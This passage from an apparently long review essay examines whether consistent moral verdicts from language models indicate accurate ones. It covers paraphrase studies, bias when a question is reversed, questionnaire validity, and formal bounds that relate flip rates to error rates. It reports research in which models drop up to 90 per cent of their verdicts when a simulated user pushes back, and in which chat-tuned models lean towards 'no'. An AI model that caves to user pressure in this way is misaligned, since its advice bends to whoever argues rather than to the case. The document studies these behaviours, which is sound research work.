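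Madur's more recent comparison of five current model families used only ten pairs of scenarios, too few to rank the families or rule out a fair amount of inconsistency. Its near-perfect scores fit the idea that the wording of short moral scenarios mostly no longer changes the answers of large current models, though such scenarios are probably an easy test. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, which included capable models such as GPT-4.1, retelling long Reddit posts from another point of view still changed almost a quarter of the verdicts.

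The field lacks a moral version of the study by Lunardi and colleagues, which would have dozens of models of different sizes answer thousands of paraphrased moral questions. The two studies closest to this in scale instead test the effects of pressuring the model to change its mind and of reversing the order in which it sees two options.

### When the user disagrees

The largest of these comparisons concerns vision-language models, which take an image along with text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, asked 23 of these models to judge morally charged scenes, then tried to change their verdicts in five ways. They added a misleading justification to the text, wrote one into the image, or put a tick or a cross on the image. They also started the model's reply with words that contradicted its verdict, or had a simulated user tell the model it was wrong, up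 to five times in a row. On average, 40.3 per cent of verdicts flipped.

Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not guarantee moral robustness, and that larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families are often more likely to give in to a user who disagrees. The table compares the study's flip rates for the smallest and largest models in each of its seven families, averaged over the three kinds of moral topic.

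| Family | Smallest and largest model | Flips when the user disagrees: smallest | Largest | Flips over all five methods: smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 32B | 72% | 88% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 30B | 81% | 71% | 48% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 78% | 90% | 49% | 44% |
| InternVL3 | 2B, 38B | 51% | 14% | 36% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B, 38B | 69% | 17% | 39% | 30% |
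| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, 13B | 91% | 72% | 38% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7B, 34B | 97% | 17% | 35% | 28% |

In five of the seven families, the largest model gave in to the user less often than the smallest, and in three of them the difference was very large. The conclusion that size guarantees nothing still holds, because in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 the largest model gave in more often. But the figures don't support a general rule that bigger models give in more. Across all five methods combined, the largest model was also steadier in five families, mostly by a modest margin.

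The effect of size varies so much between model families that something else must also matter, and differences in training are an obvious candidate. One 27-billion-parameter Gemma model abandons 90 per cent of its verdicts when the user disagrees. Nothing in the scene has changed, so the model probably hasn't misread it each time. The capability argument explains why a model would stop being confused by wording, but not why it would stop deferring to the user.

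The comparison also shows a version of the left arm of the U, with the smallest LLaVA-1.6 model more consistent than the larger ones. A tick or cross on the picture changed only 0.5 per cent of the smallest model's verdicts, compared with 20 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version and 11 per cent for the largest. Liu and colleagues attribute the steadiness of some early models to poor vision, since a model that barely takes in the picture won't be swayed by a symbol on it. So a very high consistency score on moral verdicts, too, can mean that the model has missed something.

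Newer models were not reliably steadier either. At 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 changed its verdict somewhat more often than its predecessor InternVL3 when the user disagreed. But Qwen3-VL changed its verdict less often than Qwen2.5-VL at similar small sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL flipped 56 per cent of its verdicts, against 78 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

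These tests are much harsher than paraphrasing, and some may change more than the presentation. One misleading justification describes a refugee separated from their children as a criminal. Liu and colleagues hold that this doesn't change the moral question, but a person might reasonably want to know it before judging.

### What a larger judge gains

*Consistency Is Not Validity* separates consistency from accuracy more cleanly by comparing two versions of Google's Gemma 4, one with about 4 billion parameters and one with 31 billion. Both models judged which of two arguments on the same topic was better, for 15,000 pairs. Crowd workers' ratings determined which argument counted as the winner. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A pair counted as resolved if the model preferred the same argument both times, and as unresolved if it switched or declared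 a tie.

The smaller judge left 33.5 per cent of pairs unresolved, and the larger one left 10.7 per cent. But on the pairs they resolved, the two were almost equally accurate, at 78.5 and 80.4 per cent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* concludes that model size mainly improves consistency under reordering.

The larger judge would still be noticeably more accurate in ordinary use, where a judge sees each pair once, in one order. When a judge's preference depends on the order, it picks the winner in one order and the loser in the other, so it is right half the time. If these unresolved pairs are counted as half right, the smaller judge would be right on about 69 per cent of all pairs and the larger one on about 77 per cent. Consistency and accuracy did rise together with size here, and some 6.5 of the 8 points come from the fall in unresolved pairs.

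This is probably the clearest support for the capability view in any task close to moral judgement, and it also shows how narrow the gain can be. On the pairs where people's preference was strongest, the smaller judge changed its preference with the order 22.7 per cent of the time, against 2.6 per cent for the larger one. Those pairs are not hard, so the likely cause is the smaller model's limited ability. But the larger judge's resolved answers were only slightly more likely to be right. Where people's preference was weakest, both judges' resolved answers were only a little better than chance, at 55.0 per cent for the smaller and 57.1 per cent for the larger.

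The task is to judge the quality of arguments, not whether an act was wrong. Reversing the order of two arguments is also a different change from rewording them, so the result may not apply to paraphrase consistency.

### Capability and agreement with people

The capability view also predicts that more capable models make better moral judgments. The most systematic evidence again comes from the Moral Machine and measures how closely models match human preferences, not whether their judgments are right.

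For each model, researchers estimate how much its choices depend on nine factors, such as whether a potential victim is young, is crossing legally or is a pet. If changing a character from old to young makes the model 50 percentage points more likely to spare them, the effect of age is 0.5. The nine effects form a profile, and the distance between the model's profile and the human one measures how far its priorities are from people's.

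*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) found that larger models tended to have smaller distances, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across 23 openly available models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the smaller models were between 1.1 and 1.6.

A model that ignores who is in the scenario, whether it answers at random or always picks the first option, would have an effect of zero for every factor. Its distance from human preferences would be about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the study's rounded human values. Many of the small models were therefore no closer to human preferences than random answers would be, and a few were further away. The 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, at around 2.0, tended to save the smaller group. Larger models come closer to human preferences partly because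 they can follow the scenario, which fits the capability argument well.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, from 270 million to a trillion parameters, and found a stronger correlation of −0.73. On average, a model's distance from people is proportional to its size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation. The trend remains after adjusting for differences between model families, though the sizes of the commercial models are third-party estimates.

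Takemoto also found that the distances vary less among larger models, and describes this as more reliable and consistent moral judgement. But this variation is between models, and it can shrink even if each model changes its verdicts when the wording changes, so it is not evidence about paraphrase consistency.

Newer models didn't reliably do better. After Takemoto accounted for size, a model's release date made no further difference, although 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that some updates moved models closer to people and others moved them further away. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance from people rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.9 to 1.0, was further from people than most versions of the older GPT-4, at 0.6 to 0.8.

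Claude 3 Opus fits the capability view particularly poorly. It was the most capable model of the Claude 3 series, yet its distance from average human preferences, 1.2, was greater than that of Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest. Along with two other Claude models, Opus strongly favoured humans over pets, but it also tended to spare passengers over pedestrians, less fit people over fitter ones and people of low status over people of high status, all of which reverse the average human preference. Its choices evidently depended on who was in each scenario, but it ranked them differently from the public. Some might even consider it an improvement not to favour executives over homeless people, but distance from the public can't settle that because it treats the average preference as the target.

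### Moral reasoning and general benchmarks

*MoReBench* (2025) seems to contradict the capability view. It compares models' moral reasoning with their performance on four general measures: users' preferences between chatbots, expert-level questions, competition mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, which the study calls negligible. Smaller models often scored best. GPT-5-mini beat the full GPT-5 on all five aspects of reasoning that the benchmark grades, and the smaller of OpenAI's two open models also beat the larger on all five.

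To produce these scores, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify an affected party or explain how it weighs two duties against each other. Another language model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. First, it is based on only 14 models. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and the measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

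Second, the scores depend on length. A long chain of reasoning has more chances to mention something on the list, and the study suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. When the study divides each score by the length of the reasoning, the largest model comes first in four of the five families that include different sizes. This correction is harsh because it halves the score of a model that writes twice as much, however good the additional reasoning is. But since the ranking reverses when length is treated differently, it is poor evidence that capability doesn't matter.

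Third, *MoReBench* is designed to grade a model's reasoning regardless of its conclusion. When philosophers wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions to the same 30 cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference easily explained by chance. The scores therefore measure neither accuracy nor agreement with people. The results give some reason to doubt that models skilled at mathematics and programming are automatically good at weighing moral considerations, but they don't show whether capable models give steadier or more accurate verdicts.

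### Thinking before answering

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If inconsistency comes from careless reading, reasoning first should reduce it. Researchers can test this on a single model by comparing its answers with and without reasoning.

Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each of their non-moral questions five times and took the most common answer. Among the models that could do this, accuracy typically rose by less than 3 per cent, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7 per cent. Most of these models had no special training in reasoning, so the result may not apply to current models.

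Madur used moral scenarios to test models that do have such training. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs of paraphrases to nine, and no family improved. A change of one pair is too small to mean much. When only the demographic details of the people changed, reasoning made three of the five families more consistent and none less so. If reasoning helps, it may help models ignore irrelevant facts more than it helps them ignore differences in wording.

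Turning reasoning on changed between 1 per cent of verdicts (Claude and Gemini) and 9 per cent (Qwen3.5). Some of these changes could be ordinary variation, because verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios when they were repeated in the same mode. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens, or word-pieces, per answer and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so Claude's verdicts may have changed less because it did little extra reasoning.

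Reasoning seems to improve agreement with people more, at least in weaker models. Takemoto found that models with extended reasoning were closer to human preferences than others of the same size, and that the advantage was greater for small models. One would expect this if reasoning makes up for some of the understanding that small models lack and large models mostly already have.

Madur's results also bear on the assumption that models which understand a case will judge it correctly. All five model families are highly capable and were nearly perfect on the paraphrase test, yet they disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without reasoning first. The verdicts are yes or no, so if those scenarios have right answers, at least one capable and apparently consistent model got each of them wrong. With reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed on a disputed scenario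 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but this improvement is too uncertain to rely on, and about a third of the pairs still disagreed.

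## The view that consistency can expose bad judgment but not certify good judgment

According to the third view, failing a consistency test reveals a fault, but passing one leaves open whether the model judges well. If a model calls an act acceptable in one wording and wrong in another, and the rewording changed nothing morally relevant, one of the two verdicts must be mistaken. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, as the disagreements among Madur's models show.

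### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this argument for AI systems whose answers people can't check. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive that stage to win. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which. To run such a check, an examiner needs to know only how the right answers to several questions must be related.

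Fluri and colleagues tested consistency in chess, forecasting and law. The main chess program they tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09 per cent). Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

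The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table shows the share of tests in which a model broke the rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (a world record can't get worse) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
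| The chances of two events fit with the chance of each given the other | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better on the first three rules but only a little better on the last, so a model that does well on simple checks can still fail a more complicated one. Improving one kind of consistency also did not reliably improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both, its wide violations of the first rule fell to 2.9 per cent. Its wide violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, though this is a difference of only about five questions out of 104.

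In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. A different record could justify a different decision, but a worse record should not lead the model to grant bail it had refused.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that a consistency violation is a clear sign not to trust a model with important decisions, but that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors. Their argument assumes that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it, and some philosophers deny that moral questions have right answers. Those philosophers could still object to an adviser whose verdict on Nadia depends on whether the story mentions Saturday or Sunday, since nobody thinks the day matters.

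The argument also works better for verdicts than for recommendations. If it's acceptable for Nadia to spend the day with either her friend or her brother, a model can recommend the friend once and the brother another time without making a mistake. But it has made a mistake if it calls cancelling on the friend acceptable one time and wrong another.

### A bias that appears when the question is reversed

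Reversing a question can expose a fault that ordinary rewording would miss. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and found that most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, whichever action "no" favoured. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone whose roommate has a serious problem while they are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on it. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question this way produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people, and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

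A model that always said "no" would pass any consistency test that never reversed the question, but its advice would depend on whether the user asked the original question or its reverse.

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Whether that is a fault is a moral question that a consistency test can't settle. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a model could apply that principle consistently even if the principle were wrong or the model gave it too much weight.

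Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both strongly, while the version without that training did not. This is further reason to doubt that models give inconsistent verdicts only because they misunderstand the case.

Newer models still have the problem, but it has become harder to detect. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models. The study varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 on the ordinary reversed questions, where −1 would mean always answering "no". Most of this bias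 came from the word "no" itself, and the rest came from its position as the second option.

GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, scored −0.08 on the same test, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But when Huang used neutral labels, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. In the yes/no version, an opposite bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this. A supervisor who checked only reversed yes/no questions would have rated Luna among the best of the models, even though it had the largest bias towards affirming the question.

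A model can also pass a consistency test because the questions are too easy for it. Huang found that a bias changes the verdict mostly on dilemmas where the model is close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed almost no bias from the answer words, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its biases had few chances to change a verdict. Two models with the same flip rate may therefore differ greatly in how easily their verdicts change on new questions.

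When models stated their decisions in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course of action, and two other models that classified these decisions agreed on 99.3 per cent of them. The resulting verdicts also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same actions. Some yes-no bias may therefore come from the way researchers ask for the verdict. A consistency check can expose this problem but can't by itself distinguish it from a fault in the model's judgment.

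In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about how well models agree with people therefore no longer hold. Such flips cast doubt on the measurement of agreement, whether or not agreement with people is the right goal.

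### Why a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing

Psychologists have long distinguished reliability, which means getting the same result again, from validity, which means measuring the right thing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) states the usual rule that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. An employer could measure applicants' shoe sizes with near-perfect reliability and learn nothing about their honesty. An honesty test with mostly random scores would also be useless, even if every question was about honesty.

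A standard formula shows how much low reliability limits a test. Treat each score as the sum of a true value and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in the true values. If the errors on two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

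Random errors spread out each set of scores without making the two sets rise and fall together, so they lower the correlation. Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root is the highest correlation one should expect to observe, apart from chance.

Suppose a moral questionnaire has a reliability of 0.49 and a measure of moral behaviour has a reliability of 0.81. Even if both measured exactly the same trait, their scores should correlate at only 0.63, the square root of 0.49 × 0.81. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would expect to observe about 0.32, which would probably not be statistically significant in a study of 16 models. Raising both reliabilities to 1 would increase the maximum expected correlation from 0.63 to 1. But if the questionnaire measured something unrelated to behaviour, the true correlation would be zero, and no improvement in reliability would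 raise it.

Consistency scores can't directly replace reliability in this formula, because a consistency score measures how often one model repeats its answer, while reliability here depends on how clearly the scores distinguish one model from another. If every model condemned torture however the question was worded, each would be perfectly consistent, but their scores would be identical and could not predict differences in behaviour.

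### Steady questionnaire answers, different advice

Jung and colleagues tested this distinction on 17 models, using established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. One of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, measures how strongly someone endorses five values: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The researchers reworded its items, reversed the order of the answer options, or changed the colon at the end of the prompt to a question mark. They then counted how many of each model's answers stayed exactly the same.

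| Change to the morality questionnaire | Average share of answers unchanged | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 63% | 41% (Gemma 3 12B) | 85% (Centaur) |
| Answer options reversed | 58% | 40% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 72% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Colon changed to a question mark | 88% | 61% (Gemma 3 1B) | 97% (three models) |

These scores look low partly because even a one-step move on the rating scale counts as a change. Jung and colleagues also gave the original and reworded items to 150 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 144 who passed the attention checks. Most models were about as consistent as people, at least by the study's lenient standard, which flags a model only if its score falls well outside the usual human range. The researchers did not test people on reversed options, where they expected almost no change.

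The results also do not support the view that more capable models are more consistent. When the researchers reworded the morality items, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept 64 per cent of its answers and the 70-billion-parameter version kept 63 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 kept 65 per cent and the 72-billion-parameter version kept 56 per cent.

Jung and colleagues asked models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas to test whether the questionnaire predicts what they do. In one, an employee must decide whether to tell colleagues about an event that her boss has deliberately excluded them from. Keeping quiet counts as siding with authority. If the questionnaire measured the values behind a model's advice, the models that endorsed authority most strongly on the questionnaire should have sided with it most often in the dilemmas.

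For all five values, the correlations between questionnaire answers and advice were negative or weakly positive. The results for sexism and racism were worse. Models with less sexist questionnaire answers tended to use more gender stereotypes in reference letters. Models with less racist answers tended to have a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white users and the worse ones they recommended to Black users.

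Low reliability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The variation in advice scores over five runs suggests a test-retest reliability of roughly 0.75 to 0.9, high enough to allow a strong correlation. Random error in the questionnaire could still have weakened a positive relationship, but according to the formula, it should only pull a correlation towards zero, not make a positive one negative. Chance could make it negative, since this comparison has only 16 models.

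The advice tasks are also a questionable measure of moral values. In one dilemma, a normally peaceful dog has seriously injured a child, and the scoring counts putting the dog down as the caring choice, though many people would disagree. The models also differed little on some values. For example, they sided with authority in 23 to 34 per cent of the relevant dilemmas, which leaves little variation for a questionnaire to predict. The study gives good reason not to assume that stable questionnaire answers predict advice, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

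The questionnaires agreed with one another roughly as they do in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. With 17 models, none of the three correlations Jung and colleagues checked was statistically significant, and even a strong correlation between questionnaires would not show that either one predicts behaviour.

### Coherent values that still differ

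Economists face a similar problem when they value clean rivers. No market sets a price for them, so researchers ask people how they would vote on a policy that costs a certain amount, then test whether the answers make sense together. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this method to six models by asking each to advise a household how to vote on a tax for cleaner water. They varied the household's income, the extent of the improvement, and the annual tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000 and lasted five years.

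In this test, support should fall as the tax rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first answers for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000. Its resampling consistency was therefore perfect, but it failed the most basic check of whether it was weighing costs against benefits. A tendency to say "yes" may partly explain this, since Alexander and Kling did not reverse the order of the options.

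Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models, passed every test the researchers could score, but they assigned very different values to the same modest improvement in a distant watershed. Sonnet 5's answers implied that a household earning $75,000 should pay up to about $462 a year for it, while Terra's implied $925. If the tax were $700, Sonnet 5 would usually advise the household to vote no and Terra would usually advise it to vote yes.

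The corresponding estimate from a survey of people was $165. Across all the scenarios at this income, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones and Terra's about six times. Human estimates are uncertain too, so this difference doesn't prove the models wrong. But coherence didn't lead both models to the same answer, and it didn't guarantee that either answer was right. Alexander and Kling call passing these tests a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a model's judgment. They add that a model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income, without considering the case.

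### Adding noise to a moral case

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, apply the same reasoning more directly to ethics. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short moral cases. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first seeing the case alone and then with added noise such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. A separate program measured how similar the lists were in meaning.

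The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists remained similar, with average similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.86 across models. Every model scored clearly above the baseline for lists from unrelated cases, which was between 0.57 and 0.69. This is encouraging, but the standard is low, because a list could lose an important consideration and still resemble the original far more than it resembled a list for another case. A more demanding test would compare these scores with the similarity between two lists that the model produced for the same unchanged case.

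Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at detecting failure than at certifying success. They give the example of a model that would appear perfectly consistent because it produces the same generic list every time. Their comparison with unrelated cases should reveal this problem, since the model's lists for those cases would be just as similar. But the comparison would not detect a model that picked out details specific to each case and always overlooked the most important ones.

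The method can, however, extend evidence of good judgment from other sources. Kilov and colleagues start from earlier comparisons with people, which suggest that models recognise the right features in clearly presented cases. If a model lists the same features in a noisy version of a case, it has probably got that version right too. This conclusion is only as strong as the earlier evidence, much of which comes from other cases and older models.

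### When the wording carries moral information

Inconsistency exposes bad judgment only if the two questions are equivalent. Nadia might write that she "bailed on" her friend or that she "asked him to manage without her". Both could describe the same text message, but the first suggests that she feels guilty and the second that she expected him to cope. A careful reader's judgment might reflect that difference, and so might a model's. Telling the story from another person's point of view can change such clues even more.

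Each way of dealing with this problem has a drawback. Fluri and colleagues mostly used strict rules so that every violation would be a real error, accepting that they would find fewer violations. Even so, they acknowledge that some of their paraphrases could plausibly describe different events. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check the added details in a sample of 30 cases, and the experts almost always agreed that the details were irrelevant. This is reassuring, but the check relies on human moral judgment, which a consistency test was supposed to make less necessary.

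Comparing models with people is another safeguard. If people change their answers after a rewording as often as a model does, the rewording may have changed the meaning, or people may be inconsistent too. By this standard, most of the changes that Jung and colleagues found after rewording are weak evidence against the models. The yes-no bias is stronger evidence, because the same reversal affected the models at least twice as much as it affected people.

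Wording matters even for reversed questions. Someone who neither approves nor opposes a policy can answer "no" when asked whether they approve of it and "no" when asked whether they oppose it, without contradiction. That defence doesn't work for staying on a call or leaving it, since the person has to do one or the other. Nor does it explain why a model's verdict would change with the order of the options or with whether they are labelled with letters or numbers. Flips after such trivial changes are the clearest evidence of a fault, although a very small bias can cause a flip in a close case.

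## Why the correlation can be positive, negative or zero

If a model gives conflicting verdicts on two equivalent questions, one verdict must be wrong, but matching verdicts can both be right or both be wrong. Consistency can therefore rise with accuracy in one group of models, fall as accuracy rises in another, and be unrelated to accuracy in a third.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a model matches the reference answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time someone asks. Two answers agree if both are right, which has probability p × p, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). If the answers are independent, then:

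chance that two answers agree = p² + (1 − p)²

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a more general version of this formula to calculate how often two decision makers with different accuracies would agree by chance. For a single model, the chance of agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5, and reaches 1 when p is 0 or 1. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on a question agrees with itself 82 per cent of the time, and so does one that is right 10 per cent of the time.

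A consistency score averages this chance over all the questions. The table shows, for three invented models, how often two answers to the same question are both right, split or both wrong.

| Model | Chance of being right | Accuracy | Consistency | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 on every question | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| T | 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
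| U | 0.6 on every question | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Consistency is the sum of "both right" and "both wrong", so the score rewards a repeated mistake as much as a repeated right answer.

S is both more accurate and more consistent than U, so a study of models like these two would find a positive relation. S is more accurate than T but less consistent, which gives a negative relation. T and U are equally accurate but have very different consistency scores, so comparing them shows no relation. Across all three models, the correlation is only 0.14.

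A second formula shows what determines the sign. If a is a model's accuracy and v is the variance of p across questions (the average squared distance between p and a), then:

consistency = 1 − 2a(1 − a) + 2v

For U, v is zero and consistency is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. For T, v is 0.24, which adds 0.48 and brings consistency to 1. The variance v is large when a model is reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others. Among models with similar variances, the more accurate ones will be more consistent if the models are right more than half the time, and less consistent if they are right less than half the time. Large differences in variance between models can hide or reverse either pattern.

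*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses the same algebra to study majority voting. If someone asks U each question three times and takes the majority answer, U's accuracy rises from 60 to 64.8 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent with enough repetitions. T's accuracy stays at 60 per cent regardless of the number of repetitions. So when two models are equally accurate, the less consistent one can be more useful. In tests on two non-moral tasks, Liu also found a model that was less accurate than another on single answers but more accurate after voting.

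Real models fall between these extremes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed little between wordings, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates of more than 23 per cent in the worst cases. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so a model's accuracy can stay stable even when its answers change.

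### From flips to errors

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions and flips on 18 of them. Each flip contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 18 of the 200 verdicts, or 9 per cent, are wrong. The pairs that agree may add more errors, since both verdicts can be wrong. In general:

error rate ≥ flip rate ÷ 2

In Nadia's case, the most common verdict was "acceptable" for four of the wordings and "wrong" for the fifth, which gives a flip rate of 40 per cent. At least 20 per cent of these verdicts must be incorrect, because one is incorrect if the right answer is "acceptable" and four are if it is "wrong".

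A second bound limits accuracy from both sides. Since the variance v can't be negative, average consistency C is at least 1 − 2a(1 − a). Solving for a gives:

(1 − √(2C − 1)) ÷ 2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2C − 1)) ÷ 2

If C is 0.82, √(2C − 1) is 0.8, so accuracy can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. For example, a model could have a 0.9 chance of being right on some questions and a 0.1 chance on the rest. Both kinds of question have a consistency of 0.82, so changing the mix changes the accuracy but not the consistency.

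| Consistency | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The range of possible accuracies widens as consistency rises. A model with a consistency score of 0.68 cannot be more than 80 per cent accurate, while a model with a perfect score can have any accuracy.

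In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake derived both bounds for pairs of classifiers trained on different examples. They note that the lower bound can be far below the actual error when classifiers repeatedly make the same mistakes.

The flip rate equals the error rate in one special case. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained pairs of image-recognition networks that differed only in random details of their training. The networks' disagreement rate was close to their average error rate, even though measuring disagreement requires no answer key. Jiang and Baek show that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are *calibrated*, meaning that how often they give an answer matches how often that answer is right.

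If a model's moral verdicts were calibrated, then among the questions it answers "acceptable" 80 per cent of the time, the reference answer would be "acceptable" for 80 per cent. On these questions, the model would flip on 32 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). It would also be wrong 32 per cent of the time, because it would be wrong 20 per cent of the time on the four fifths of questions where "acceptable" is right and 80 per cent on the rest. In a group of calibrated models, consistency would predict accuracy perfectly. But T is far from calibrated, since it never flips and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Checking whether a real model is calibrated requires an answer key.

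### What the bounds assume

Both bounds assume that each question has one right answer and that rewording doesn't change it. If the two wordings in some pairs have different right answers, the share of those pairs must be subtracted from the flip rate before it is halved. With a flip rate of 18 per cent and 5 per cent of pairs having different right answers, the guaranteed error rate falls from 9 to 6.5 per cent.

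Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, describe two ways in which a coherent model can give conflicting answers. The question may be ambiguous, so the model reads it differently each time, or the model may have no preference between the options. They cite an experiment that made models choose which country's citizens to save. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the earlier variation may have come from forcing the model to choose when it had no preference.

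The square-root bound also assumes that the two answers are independent and equally likely to be right. For Nadia's five wordings, it gives an error rate of at least 28 per cent, but the true rate is 20 per cent if "acceptable" is right. The bound is too high because each of the ten pairs compares two different wordings from a short list, whereas independent draws would sometimes pick the same wording twice. The simpler bound, half the flip rate, doesn't need this assumption and is safer for small sets of paraphrases.

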